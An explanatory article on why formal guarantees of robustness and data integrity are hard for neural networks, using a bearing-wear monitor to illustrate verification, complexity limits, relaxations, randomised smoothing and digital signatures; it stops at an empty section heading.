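# Why formal guarantees of robustness and data integrity remain difficult for machine-learning systems

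## What robustness, data integrity and a formal guarantee mean

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Companies want to use such programs in aircraft, cars, hospitals and factories, where regulators expect evidence that a system does its job without causing harm. Much of that evidence concerns robustness, which is a model's ability to keep giving acceptable outputs when its inputs change in specified ways. Much of the rest concerns data integrity, which means that data are authentic, unaltered since a known point, and accurate enough for their use. The strongest evidence for either would be a formal guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds under stated assumptions.

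Aircraft bearings wear out, but replacing them on a fixed schedule discards some that are still usable. *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023), a joint study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, examined a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. The estimate is meant for maintenance crews on the ground. If it is wrong, they may leave a worn bearing in service or scrap a good one.

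An airline would want a guarantee that a little noise in one sensor cannot change the estimate of a bearing's remaining life from 900 hours to 90, and that the estimate will not rise as the signs of wear get worse. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) turns requirements of this kind into mathematical properties that a program can check. The estimator is also a public benchmark for verification tools. The airline would also want to know that the recordings used to train the network came from real bearings with correctly measured failure times, which no analysis of the finished network can establish.

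### How a network computes and learns

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes it as a graph of nodes, each of which performs a small operation on the numbers it receives and passes on the result. A typical node multiplies each incoming number by a constant, called a weight, adds the products and one more constant, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the larger of zero and its input, so 3 stays 3 and −3 becomes 0. This nonlinearity allows a large enough network to approximate any continuous function, whereas without it any number of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. The last layer produces either a number, such as hours of remaining life, or a score for each possible class, and the class with the highest score is the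 network's answer.

A network with two inputs is enough to follow the rest. Imagine a simplified monitor that only sorts bearings into "worn" and "sound". Its inputs, in scaled units, are the load on the bearing and the amount by which vibration exceeds its normal level. Two ReLU units supply the scores:

- worn = max(0, load + vibration)
- sound = max(0, load − vibration)

A heavy load raises both scores equally, while vibration widens the gap between them. At a load of 1.0 and a vibration of 0.3, the scores are 1.3 and 0.7, and the monitor outputs "worn".

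The weights here are all 1 or −1, chosen by hand for easy arithmetic. In a real network, training sets them. Engineers collect examples, each pairing an input with its right answer, such as a stretch of sensor readings and the number of hours the bearing then lasted. They pick a loss, a formula that measures how bad a prediction is, such as the squared difference between the predicted and true values. The weights start at random values. The training program finds the direction of change in the weights that lowers the average loss fastest, moves them a small step that way, and repeats this until the loss is low enough or the steps become tiny. This procedure lowers the average error on the examples but is not designed to make the network robust, and Albarghouthi notes that the resulting networks are generally not very robust to disturbed inputs.

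### Local robustness

The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness, which concerns the neighbourhood of one given input x. Write f_k(x) for the score of class k, and y for the correct class. The network is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f_y(x′) > f_k(x′) for every class k other than y.

The double bars stand for a distance. One common choice is the largest change in any single reading. With ε = 0.2, all the readings can change at once, each by up to 0.2. The inputs x′ that satisfy the condition form the perturbation set.

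Suppose the monitor's input x is the reading above (load 1.0, vibration 0.3), the bearing really is worn, and ε = 0.2. The load then lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the vibration between 0.1 and 0.5. Load plus vibration is at least 0.9 and load minus vibration is at least 0.3, so both ReLU units receive positive numbers and pass them on unchanged. The worn score therefore exceeds the sound score by twice the vibration, or at least 0.2, and the property holds for all of the infinitely many readings in the set. The same reasoning works for any ε below 0.3. The property fails at ε = 0.4. One counterexample is a load of 1.0 and a vibration of −0.1, which gives a worn score of 0.9 and a sound score of 1.1, so the monitor classifies the worn bearing as sound.

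Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define robustness by the class the network itself assigns to x rather than the correct class, as many researchers do. If the network is wrong at x, a proof of this kind shows only that it gives the same wrong class all around x. For a network that outputs a number, the natural condition is that the output changes by no more than a stated amount, such as a number of hours for the bearing estimator.

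A local guarantee also leaves readings outside the checked neighbourhoods without a proof, and the airline cares about every reading its fleet will ever produce. Kirov and colleagues began with properties meant for all inputs, but reduced them to local properties at the points of a test dataset to make verification manageable. They left bounds on the quality of that approximation to future work.

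Different fields use these terms differently. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) uses "stability" for a model's response to small disturbances around its training points, which is close to what verification researchers call local robustness. Cofer keeps "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to operate.

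### Testing, statistical evidence and proof

People usually gain confidence in software by running it, but a test shows only what the program does on one input, not what it does on nearby inputs. Testing more inputs helps in small cases but soon becomes impractical, since covering every combination of ten values for each of 20 readings would take 10^20 tests.

Statistical evidence extends test results to untested inputs by assuming how inputs are drawn. If engineers draw 3,000 inputs independently from the conditions of actual use and see no failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below about one in a thousand. That may be enough for an operator, but some inputs may still cause failures, and an attacker can search for them instead of drawing inputs at random. Some verification tools offer statistical evidence where proof would take too much computation.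 In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), one tool's developers describe a statistical mode that copes better with large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

A proof covers every input in the perturbation set, as the calculation for the monitor did. For networks of realistic size, a program called a verifier has to produce the proof. The verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown" for the property it checks. It is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property.

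Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Szász and colleagues point out that a program which searches for counterexamples, and returns "true" when it finds none, is complete, because it will always return "true" when no counterexample exists. But it is not sound, because the search may miss a counterexample.

A verifier that bounds each of the monitor's scores separately can be sound but incomplete. At ε = 0.2, the "worn" score lies between 0.9 and 1.7 and the "sound" score between 0.3 and 1.1. These ranges overlap, so the verifier must return "unknown", although the property is true. The overlap arises because separate bounds ignore that both scores depend on the same load, and so allow for a low load in one and a high load in the other. At ε = 0.1, the ranges are 1.1 to 1.5 and 0.5 to 0.9, which don't overlap, so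 the verifier can prove the property.

Even a sound and complete verifier proves something only about what its users give it. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet and Elouazzani (2025) describe their work at the technology company Thales on an algorithm for a space application. They chose the verifier Marabou partly because it is complete for small ReLU networks like theirs. But because the algorithm was not designed with verification in mind, they could verify only the networks inside it, not the algorithm as a whole.

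### What a proof takes for granted

A verifier checks a system against a specification, a requirement precise enough for a proof or a program. When Alan Turing proved in 1949 that a short routine computes the factorial of its input, he could rely on the exact mathematical definition of the factorial. No formula defines which pictures show a cat, which is why people train networks for such tasks. Albarghouthi writes a specification as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs, for example "if no pixel differs from this image by more than 0.1, the predicted class is the same". This captures only part of what people want. It does not cover a slight rotation of the photograph, which can change many pixels by large amounts but leave the subject obvious. Some verification researchers, including Albarghouthi, think that finding the right specification is harder than proving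 that a system meets it.

A proof also depends on a threat model, a statement of what an attacker or a fault can change. The proof for the monitor allows both readings to drift by up to 0.2. A vibration sensor that has worked loose and reads −0.1 is outside that allowance, and this is the counterexample found at ε = 0.4. The monitor then misses the worn bearing, which stays in the aircraft, even though the proof is still valid.

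Finally, most proofs assume that a network computes with real numbers, whereas computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which comes to 0 in double precision with rounding downwards, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes to 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. The differences are usually tiny, but Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network and unsound for the one that runs. They also built networks that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and these misled every verifier they tested. Operators need not expect such a network from an honest supplier, but those who buy a model from a stranger have more reason to check which machine the proof describes.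 *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the competition's reference program also computes with finite precision, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may or may not count, depending on numerical details.

### Three senses of data integrity

Every local robustness proof starts from a reading x and a correct answer y, which both normally come from a dataset. If somebody recorded the wrong failure time for a bearing, the proof is based on a wrong answer. People can mean at least three things when they vouch for data, so it matters which one they mean.

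The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *data integrity* only as the absence of unauthorized changes to data. Cryptography is good at detecting such changes. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and changing even one bit almost certainly produces a different string. Anyone with a trustworthy copy of the original string can check the file by recomputing the string and comparing the two.

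**The origin is known.** Provenance is the record of where data came from and what was done to them. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends digital signatures on the original data and on each revision, and a signed ledger that users can add to but not delete from. A valid signature ties a dataset to the holder of a particular key, but it doesn't show that the holder measured anything properly.

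Data integrity can mean that the content is accurate and fit for its use. If a test laboratory mounts a vibration sensor badly, so that it records half the true value, the file can be intact and its signature valid even though the numbers are wrong. The numbers could also be right but describe a different type of bearing. No hash or signature can reveal either fault. The NSA guidance says something similar about signed metadata on media files, which helps to establish authenticity but cannot by itself show that the content is true.

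Official definitions of data integrity differ in scope. A 2007 security standard for industrial control systems, reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity* entry, explicitly excludes what the values represent and whether their source is trustworthy. The US intelligence community's definition, which the NSA guidance adopts, includes provenance and conformity with an organisation's rules for its data. A supplier who promises "data integrity" may therefore be promising only that the data's hash matches.

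The effect of false data also depends on when they enter the system. A false reading in operation changes one input but not the network's formula, while false training data change the weights and therefore the answers on every aircraft that carries the network. A local robustness proof covers false readings within its radius, but takes the weights as given. Operators often feed readings from service back into training, so the two kinds of data can mix. The NSA guidance recommends the same security standards for that data as for the original training set, and fresh verification each time.

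### Why nobody can trace a weight to a requirement

Conventional safety software has a different kind of assurance. Suppose the software must warn the crew when oil temperature stays above 120 degrees for ten seconds. A programmer writes a comparison and a timer, and a record links those lines of code to the requirement. Testers then choose values based on the requirement, such as 119 and 121 degrees or nine and eleven seconds, while a tool logs which lines run. Any line that no test reached needs an explanation, since a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something nobody asked for. A tutorial by the PHM Society (2010) lists the main elements of assurance under DO-178B, then the standard for airborne software, as testing against requirements, analysis of code coverage, and review of all requirements, design and code.

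Very little of this carries over to a neural network. Its code consists largely of generic multiplications and additions, and a handful of inputs will run practically all of it. Full coverage is therefore easy to achieve, but it reveals almost nothing about the network's behaviour, which depends on the weights. In the toy monitor, an engineer could defend the −1 in the sound score because vibration ought to count against a bearing. In a trained network, nobody chose any weight for such a reason; training adjusted all of them together to reduce an average error. Cofer concludes that a network's layers, neurons, weights and individual lines of code do not represent design choices that engineers can trace to specific requirements. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, also holds that a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process.

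Engineers can still state requirements on inputs and outputs, and proof is attractive for requirements of this kind. Cofer describes an analysis of an aircraft collision-avoidance network with the verification tool Marabou. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying dangerously close in the same direction. It also found that the aircraft failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended. Cofer thought in 2023 that formal methods might justify a claim that no unintended behaviour remains in networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs. Camera-based systems looked much harder, because their networks are large and it is difficult to write down what they should do.

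## Mathematical limits on proving robustness

The toy bearing monitor was easy to verify at ε = 0.2 because both of its ReLU units always passed their inputs on, so the monitor simply computed two weighted sums. At ε = 0.4, load minus vibration can range from −0.1 to 1.5, so the unit behind the "sound" score passes some inputs on and outputs zero for others. A unit is undecided when its input can be positive or negative within the perturbation set, and such units cause most of the difficulty of verification.

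### Why exact verification is hard

A verifier can handle an undecided unit by treating positive and negative inputs as separate cases, since the unit follows a linear rule in each. Once every unit has a linear rule, linear programming can settle that combination of cases efficiently. But n undecided units give 2^n combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. If all 300 units in one network were undecided, there would be about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

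Katz and colleagues showed that exact verification is NP-complete, which gives strong reason to think that no method is fast on every network, even one that avoids going through the cases. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

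The argument turns logical formulas into networks. In the problem 3-SAT, which is known to be NP-complete, a formula consists of clauses that must all hold, and each clause joins three terms with "or". The task is to decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies the whole formula. A small example is

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c).

Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not a" becomes 1 − a. One ReLU unit then handles each clause:

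- y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)
- y₂ = 1 − ReLU(1 − (1 − a) − (1 − b) − c)

If all three terms of a clause are 0, its ReLU unit outputs 1 and the clause gets the value 0. If at least one term is 1, the unit receives zero or a negative number and outputs 0, so the clause gets the value 1. The network's output is y₁ + y₂. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the second clause fails and the output is 1. With a = 1 and b = c = 0, both clauses hold and the output is 2. The formula has a solution exactly when the output can reach 2, so a verifier that can always determine whether the output stays below 2 can solve 3-SAT. The same construction works for thousands of clauses.

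A gap remains because a network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, including values such as a = 0.5 that are neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues describe extra units to exclude these values, but as printed, the units output zero at 0.5, which the accompanying condition accepts. A single ReLU unit fixes this. The expression a − ReLU(2a − 1) equals the smaller of a and 1 − a, so requiring it to be zero leaves only a = 0 and a = 1. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives another construction, with four ReLU units per clause in a single hidden layer. It needs no such condition, because rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output.

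The NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. But an airline wants to establish that no counterexample exists, and nobody knows how to give a comparably short proof of this for every network that has none.

### Which restrictions make it easier

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size, so researchers have looked for restrictions that exclude the hard ones. One candidate is limiting the number of inputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each. With d inputs, ℓ layers and n units in each hidden layer, there are at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. For one hidden layer of 100 units, this bound is about 10,000 with two inputs, which a computer can go through one by one, and about 10^40 with 20 inputs.

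Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that going through the regions is essentially the best general method if 3-SAT needs exponential time. The exponent in the running time has to grow with the number of inputs even when the network has only one hidden layer, and with the number of layers even when there are very few inputs. Approximation doesn't help in general either, since estimating a network's largest output to within any constant factor is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

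Verification also remains hard when the layers are narrow. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed that it is NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four units per layer, provided there can be many layers. The input encodes a set of true and false values in its base-4 digits, with 1 for true and 3 for false, and successive layers extract the digits one at a time. The problem is easy with one unit per layer and still open for two or three.

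Verifying some networks appears to remain hard even after a little noise destroys any exact coincidences among their weights. Soltanalian added random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, to every weight. No sound and complete verifier can be fast on average over this noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly.

The problem can become even harder if the weights themselves are uncertain. Engineers may know only that the weights satisfy certain constraints, and need to find out whether any permitted combination causes a failure. This question involves polynomials because weights in successive layers multiply each other. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that answering it can be as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution,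 which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. This holds even for networks without ReLU units, for which linear programming answers the usual questions about inputs. However, the result requires constraints that link weights to each other. The case where each weight varies independently within its own interval, which is closer to a random hardware fault, remains open.

None of these theorems shows that the networks people train resemble logic puzzles, and Soltanalian states that he makes no claim about typical trained networks. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the collision-avoidance networks, including that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is far enough away. Their solver could ignore many of the ReLU units, which reduced the number of cases by a factor of ten or more. Some architectures are also easier to analyze. For networks whose output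 is a convex function of the input, Froese and colleagues give a fast method for computing one common measure of how quickly the output can change. Engineers can choose an architecture that makes verification easier, but an operator who receives a finished network has to verify it as the supplier trained it.

### Bounds and relaxations

Verifiers usually try to avoid splitting into cases by computing ranges certain to contain the true values. The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which gave the overlapping ranges for the monitor's two scores. The verifier starts from the range of each input and computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. This takes little more computation than running the network twice, but the ranges can be much too wide.

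Suppose a network computes ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s) for s between −1 and 1. If s is negative, the second term is zero and the difference is s + 1. Otherwise, the difference is (s + 1) − s = 1. The true range is therefore [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, with ReLU(s + 1) in [0, 2] and ReLU(s) in [0, 1], so its range for the difference is [0 − 1, 2 − 0], or [−1, 2]. To reach −1, s would have to be −1 in the first term and 1 in the second. A verifier with these bounds cannot prove that the difference is never negative.

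Linear relaxation keeps track of the fact that both terms depend on s. If the input z of a ReLU unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output y satisfies three inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of y against z, these lines enclose a triangle. Its two lower sides are the ReLU function, and its upper side is the straight line joining the function's endpoints. The triangle contains every point that the real unit can produce and some that it cannot, so the verifier may consider impossible behaviour but never misses possible behaviour.

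In the example, s + 1 is never negative, so the first term is exactly s + 1. The triangle puts the second term between max(0, s) and (s + 1)/2. The difference is therefore at least (s + 1)/2, which is never negative, and at most 1, so the relaxation gives the true range, [0, 1]. If s can instead range from −2 to 1, both units are undecided. At s = −1, the relaxation allows ReLU(s + 1) to be 0 and ReLU(s) to be 1/3, although both are actually 0. Its range for the difference is [−1/3, 4/3], but the true range is still [0, 1].

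For a network with many layers, solving the full linear program can be slow. Faster methods bound each unit's function with one straight line above it and one below. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes how these methods work backwards from the output. They bound the output by a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, replace each unit in that sum with whichever of its lines keeps the bound valid, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain. The lowest and highest values of the resulting sum are easy to find by setting each input to one end of its range. The lines for each unit depend on bounds from earlier layers, so loose bounds there make later bounds looser.

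Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, use the same kind of difference to build test problems. They pair units that receive the same input plus different constants, and always subtract the output of the unit with the smaller constant from that of the other. No pair can produce a negative number, so the network is robust by construction. A relaxation that bounds the two units separately may still give a negative lower bound for each pair, and these errors add up over many pairs. If a verifier returns "unknown" on such a network, its bounds are too loose, since a one-line argument proves the property.

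### Branch and bound

Complete verifiers combine bounds with case splitting. In the example with s from −2 to 1, a single split at s = 0 recovers the exact range of the difference. If s is at least 0, both units output their inputs unchanged and the difference is exactly 1. If s is at most 0, ReLU(s) is zero and the difference is ReLU(s + 1), which lies between 0 and 1.

Branch and bound repeats this step as needed. The verifier computes bounds for the whole problem and, if they don't prove the property, splits an undecided unit or the range of an input. It then computes tighter bounds for each part, drops the parts where these bounds prove the property, and splits the rest again. It stops when no part remains or when it finds a counterexample. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) describes several such verifiers. One chooses its next split by quickly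 bounding the possible subproblems and picking the one with the tightest bounds. Another, αβ-CROWN, adds the constraints from each split to its linear bounds and processes many parts in parallel on graphics processors.

Branch and bound still faces 2^n cases in the worst case. The number it visits depends on how early the bounds allow it to drop a part. It may need only a handful of splits if the bounds are tight, but it can have to decide nearly every unit if they are loose. The quality of the relaxation therefore affects how much work even a verifier that is complete in principle must do.

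### The convex relaxation barrier

The triangle is the tightest convex region that contains the graph of one ReLU function. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Salman and colleagues showed that most fast verifiers of the time belonged to one family, which relaxes each layer separately. No verifier in this family can give a better bound than the one that uses the tightest convex region at every unit. The same limit applies to verifiers that solve the dual problem, a reformulation often used to compute bounds quickly.

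To find out how far existing tools were from this limit, Salman and colleagues computed the best bounds this family of relaxations can give, using over 22 years of processor time. For one small network that classified handwritten digits, an exact solver with a one-hour limit placed the error rate under attack between 16% and 34%. The best relaxation in the family could only show that the rate was at most 62%, a modest improvement on the 71% from a fast existing method.

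The barrier was much lower for networks trained with the relaxation in mind. For one of these, the exact error rate was 14.5%, and the best relaxation gave an upper limit of 17.2%. The exact solver also finished in time on such networks. How loose a relaxation is therefore depends on how the network was trained, so a developer who expects to need a proof can train the network in a way that makes it easier to obtain.

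Verifiers can also use relaxations outside this family. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduces a tighter one that still treats one unit at a time. But single-unit relaxations generally have trouble with very simple functions. The larger of two numbers x and y equals y + ReLU(x − y). If both lie between 0 and 1, their maximum is at most 1. The triangle relaxation allows ReLU(x − y) to be as large as (x − y + 1)/2, so at x = y = 1 it gives an upper bound of 1.5. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that the triangle relaxation is inexact for every finite ReLU network that computes the maximum, so using a different network would not solve the problem.

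Relaxing several units jointly gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) showed in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even these relaxations are incomplete for general ReLU networks. They also found that completeness can be restored either by adding a moderate number of carefully designed ReLU units to the network or by dividing the input space into convex pieces and treating each piece separately. Branch and bound already uses the second method, so the incompleteness limits what a verifier can prove in one pass, while the number of pieces determines how much computation a complete proof takes.

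### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier that runs the original one on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. A small change to the input barely alters the distribution of the noisy copies, so the most frequent answer is stable. The method does not analyse the network's units, so it works for any classifier of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found exactly how large a change the new classifier can tolerate.

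Suppose independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each number in the input x, and the original classifier then returns class A with probability at least pA and each other class with probability at most pB. An attacker changes x by δ, whose Euclidean length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of Φ, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

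The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits these two probabilities. Moving the centre of the noise by δ makes points ahead of x more likely and points behind it less likely, and the ratio depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of δ. The most fragile classifier therefore returns A for everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ, since those points lose the most probability. Measured along δ, the noise is an ordinary Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, so a boundary with probability pA behind it lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) ahead of x. After the move it is closer by ‖δ‖, and the probability of A falls to

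Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

By the same reasoning, the worst region for the runner-up lies at the far end of the direction of δ, and its probability rises from pB to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ).

Class A remains the most frequent answer as long as the first probability exceeds the second. Because Φ always increases, it is enough to compare the expressions in brackets, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives ‖δ‖ < R, with

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

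With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone, because some classifier that fits them changes its answer just beyond R.

Engineers have to estimate pA by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if every sample gets the same label, certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 runs of the classifier for a single input. At that rate, according to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 images of a standard test set takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

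### How the guarantee depends on dimension

The certified radius R limits the length of the total change to an input, but many threat models limit the change to each number separately. If an attacker can change each of d numbers by up to ε, the total change can be as long as ε√d, so R guarantees robustness only up to ε = R/√d. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so a radius of 0.64 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 allows each number to change by up to 0.012, or about three of the usual 255 steps. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the same radius allows less than half a step.

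In 2020, three groups examined whether another kind of noise would do better:

- Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that the per-pixel radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d for a large class of distributions that treat each pixel independently.
- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, showed that any noise that protects every classifier against per-pixel changes of ε needs a standard deviation of the order of ε√d in almost every pixel. For a change of one brightness step in the larger image, √d is 388, more than the whole brightness range. The exact requirement also depends on how clearly the top class wins.
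- Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, obtained the most general result. It covers noise that depends on the input, and shows that no useful smoothing scheme can certify a per-pixel radius above the order of 1/√d from class probabilities alone.

Yang and colleagues count smoothing as useful only if it leaves any two inputs distinguishable when they are at least a distance of 1 apart. They call this requirement very mild, but when distance means the largest change in any pixel, it covers even two images that differ in only one pixel, and few classes of photographs depend on so small a difference. Cohen and colleagues had already pointed out that a larger version of the same picture tolerates more noise. If each pixel becomes a four-by-four block, averaging over the block cancels much of the noise, so σ can be four times as large. The radius R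 and √d then both grow fourfold, which leaves the per-pixel guarantee unchanged. The loss in the guarantee is more serious when the extra values carry separate information, as readings from different sensors may.

The limit also applies only to methods that use nothing but class probabilities. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier method that collects more information about the classifier and certifies larger radii, but takes 100 times as long. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes another such method, double sampling, which also measures the classifier's answers under a second noise distribution. Its developers proved that it can certify a total radius that grows as √d, which would cancel the loss per pixel. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses a different weakness, the use of one noise level for all inputs. It proves that the level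 can vary as long as it stays constant within each certified region, and this improves results at both small and large radii. But per-pixel guarantees remain small, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still calls the radii inherently small. The limits on smoothing do not apply to verifiers that analyse a network's units, which can prove per-pixel robustness directly when the network is small enough.

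### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

More noise gives a larger radius but makes inputs harder to recognise. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1.0 reduced ordinary accuracy on a large image dataset from 67% to 44%. Other ways of making networks robust have also tended to lower accuracy, and *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that this loss is unavoidable in some settings.

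For example, suppose a bearing monitor has one strong indicator, which is +1 or −1 and gives the bearing's true condition in 90% of cases. It also has 900 weak readings, which each average +0.1 for a worn bearing and −0.1 for a sound one, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A single weak reading is almost useless, but averaging all 900 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 1/30, and the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time. A monitor trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak readings.

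If an attacker can change every input by up to 0.2, the strong indicator still keeps its sign, so a monitor that uses only this indicator is still right 90% of the time. But for a worn bearing, the attacker can lower the weak readings until they average −0.1, and the accurate monitor is then almost always wrong. No combination of the inputs avoids this. A worn bearing with a correct indicator and altered weak readings produces exactly the same data as a sound bearing with a wrong indicator, so any monitor that classifies the second correctly must misclassify the first.

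More data would not help, because the monitor's designer already knows everything about how the readings arise. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) makes the same point with a related example: the best possible classifier is right 94.4% of the time, while a robust one is right 88.0% of the time with or without an attack.

In the example, the readings of worn and sound bearings overlap, but real data may not. If inputs of different classes were always more than 2ε apart, their neighbourhoods of radius ε would not overlap. A classifier could then label each neighbourhood with its input's class and be both accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured these distances in four commonly used image datasets. Apart from a handful of very noisy examples, images of different classes were more than 2ε apart for the values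 of ε usual in robustness experiments.

This is good evidence that the trade-off is avoidable for such images at such distances, but weaker evidence about all the images a system might meet, because the measurements cover only the datasets. Training also may not find an accurate and robust classifier even when one exists. Two years later, *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) still reported that methods for making classifiers robust against attackers significantly reduced their ordinary accuracy. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes much of the lost accuracy to shortcuts, patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but fail when conditions change. Removing a shortcut makes a model more reliable elsewhere but less accurate on data where the shortcut works.

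Results for photographs of cats and dogs may not hold for equipment. Bearings wear gradually, so if engineers set a threshold between "sound" and "worn", some bearings will fall just above or below it. Their readings may differ by far less than any reasonable ε, and no classifier can be both correct and locally robust for all of them. Estimating a bearing's remaining hours avoids this particular conflict, because the estimate can change gradually with the readings.

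## Mathematical limits on guarantees about data

A verifier may prove that an estimator is locally robust even if somebody added false records to the bearing data it was trained on, because the proof takes the trained weights as given. Guarantees about data therefore need different mathematics. Cryptography can show that a file has not changed, and some training methods come with a proof that a limited number of bad records cannot have changed a prediction, but neither can show that the records are true.

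### What hashes and signatures prove

A matching hash is strong evidence, but not proof, that a file is unchanged. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 256-bit strings, and there are far more possible files than strings, so some different files must share a hash. The guarantee depends on how hard it is to find two such files. Trying files until two hashes match would take about 2^128 attempts, and nobody has published a practical shortcut, so engineers can safely rely on a match.

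A digital signature also links the file to a signer, who holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. A program computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check it. NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists two assurances: the claimed signatory signed the information, and nobody has modified it since. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, a recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the signer cannot easily deny having signed. These assurances assume that the private key stayed secret and that forging a signature without it is computationally infeasible. Quantum computers threaten the second assumption for older schemes, and in August 2024 the US government approved two signature standards designed to resist quantum attacks.

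A digital signature on a data file is valid even if the file contains false failure times for bearings, readings from a badly mounted sensor, changes an intruder made just before signing, or records an employee added to plant a backdoor. A better signature scheme would not help, because the signing program receives only the file and a key, which are not enough to determine how long a bearing lasted.

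A valid signature narrows down when the data could have been corrupted and who could have done it. Either the data was already corrupted when it was signed, or someone misused the key. Industrial tools that sign readings close to the sensor leave less time for tampering beforehand.

### What a consistency check misses

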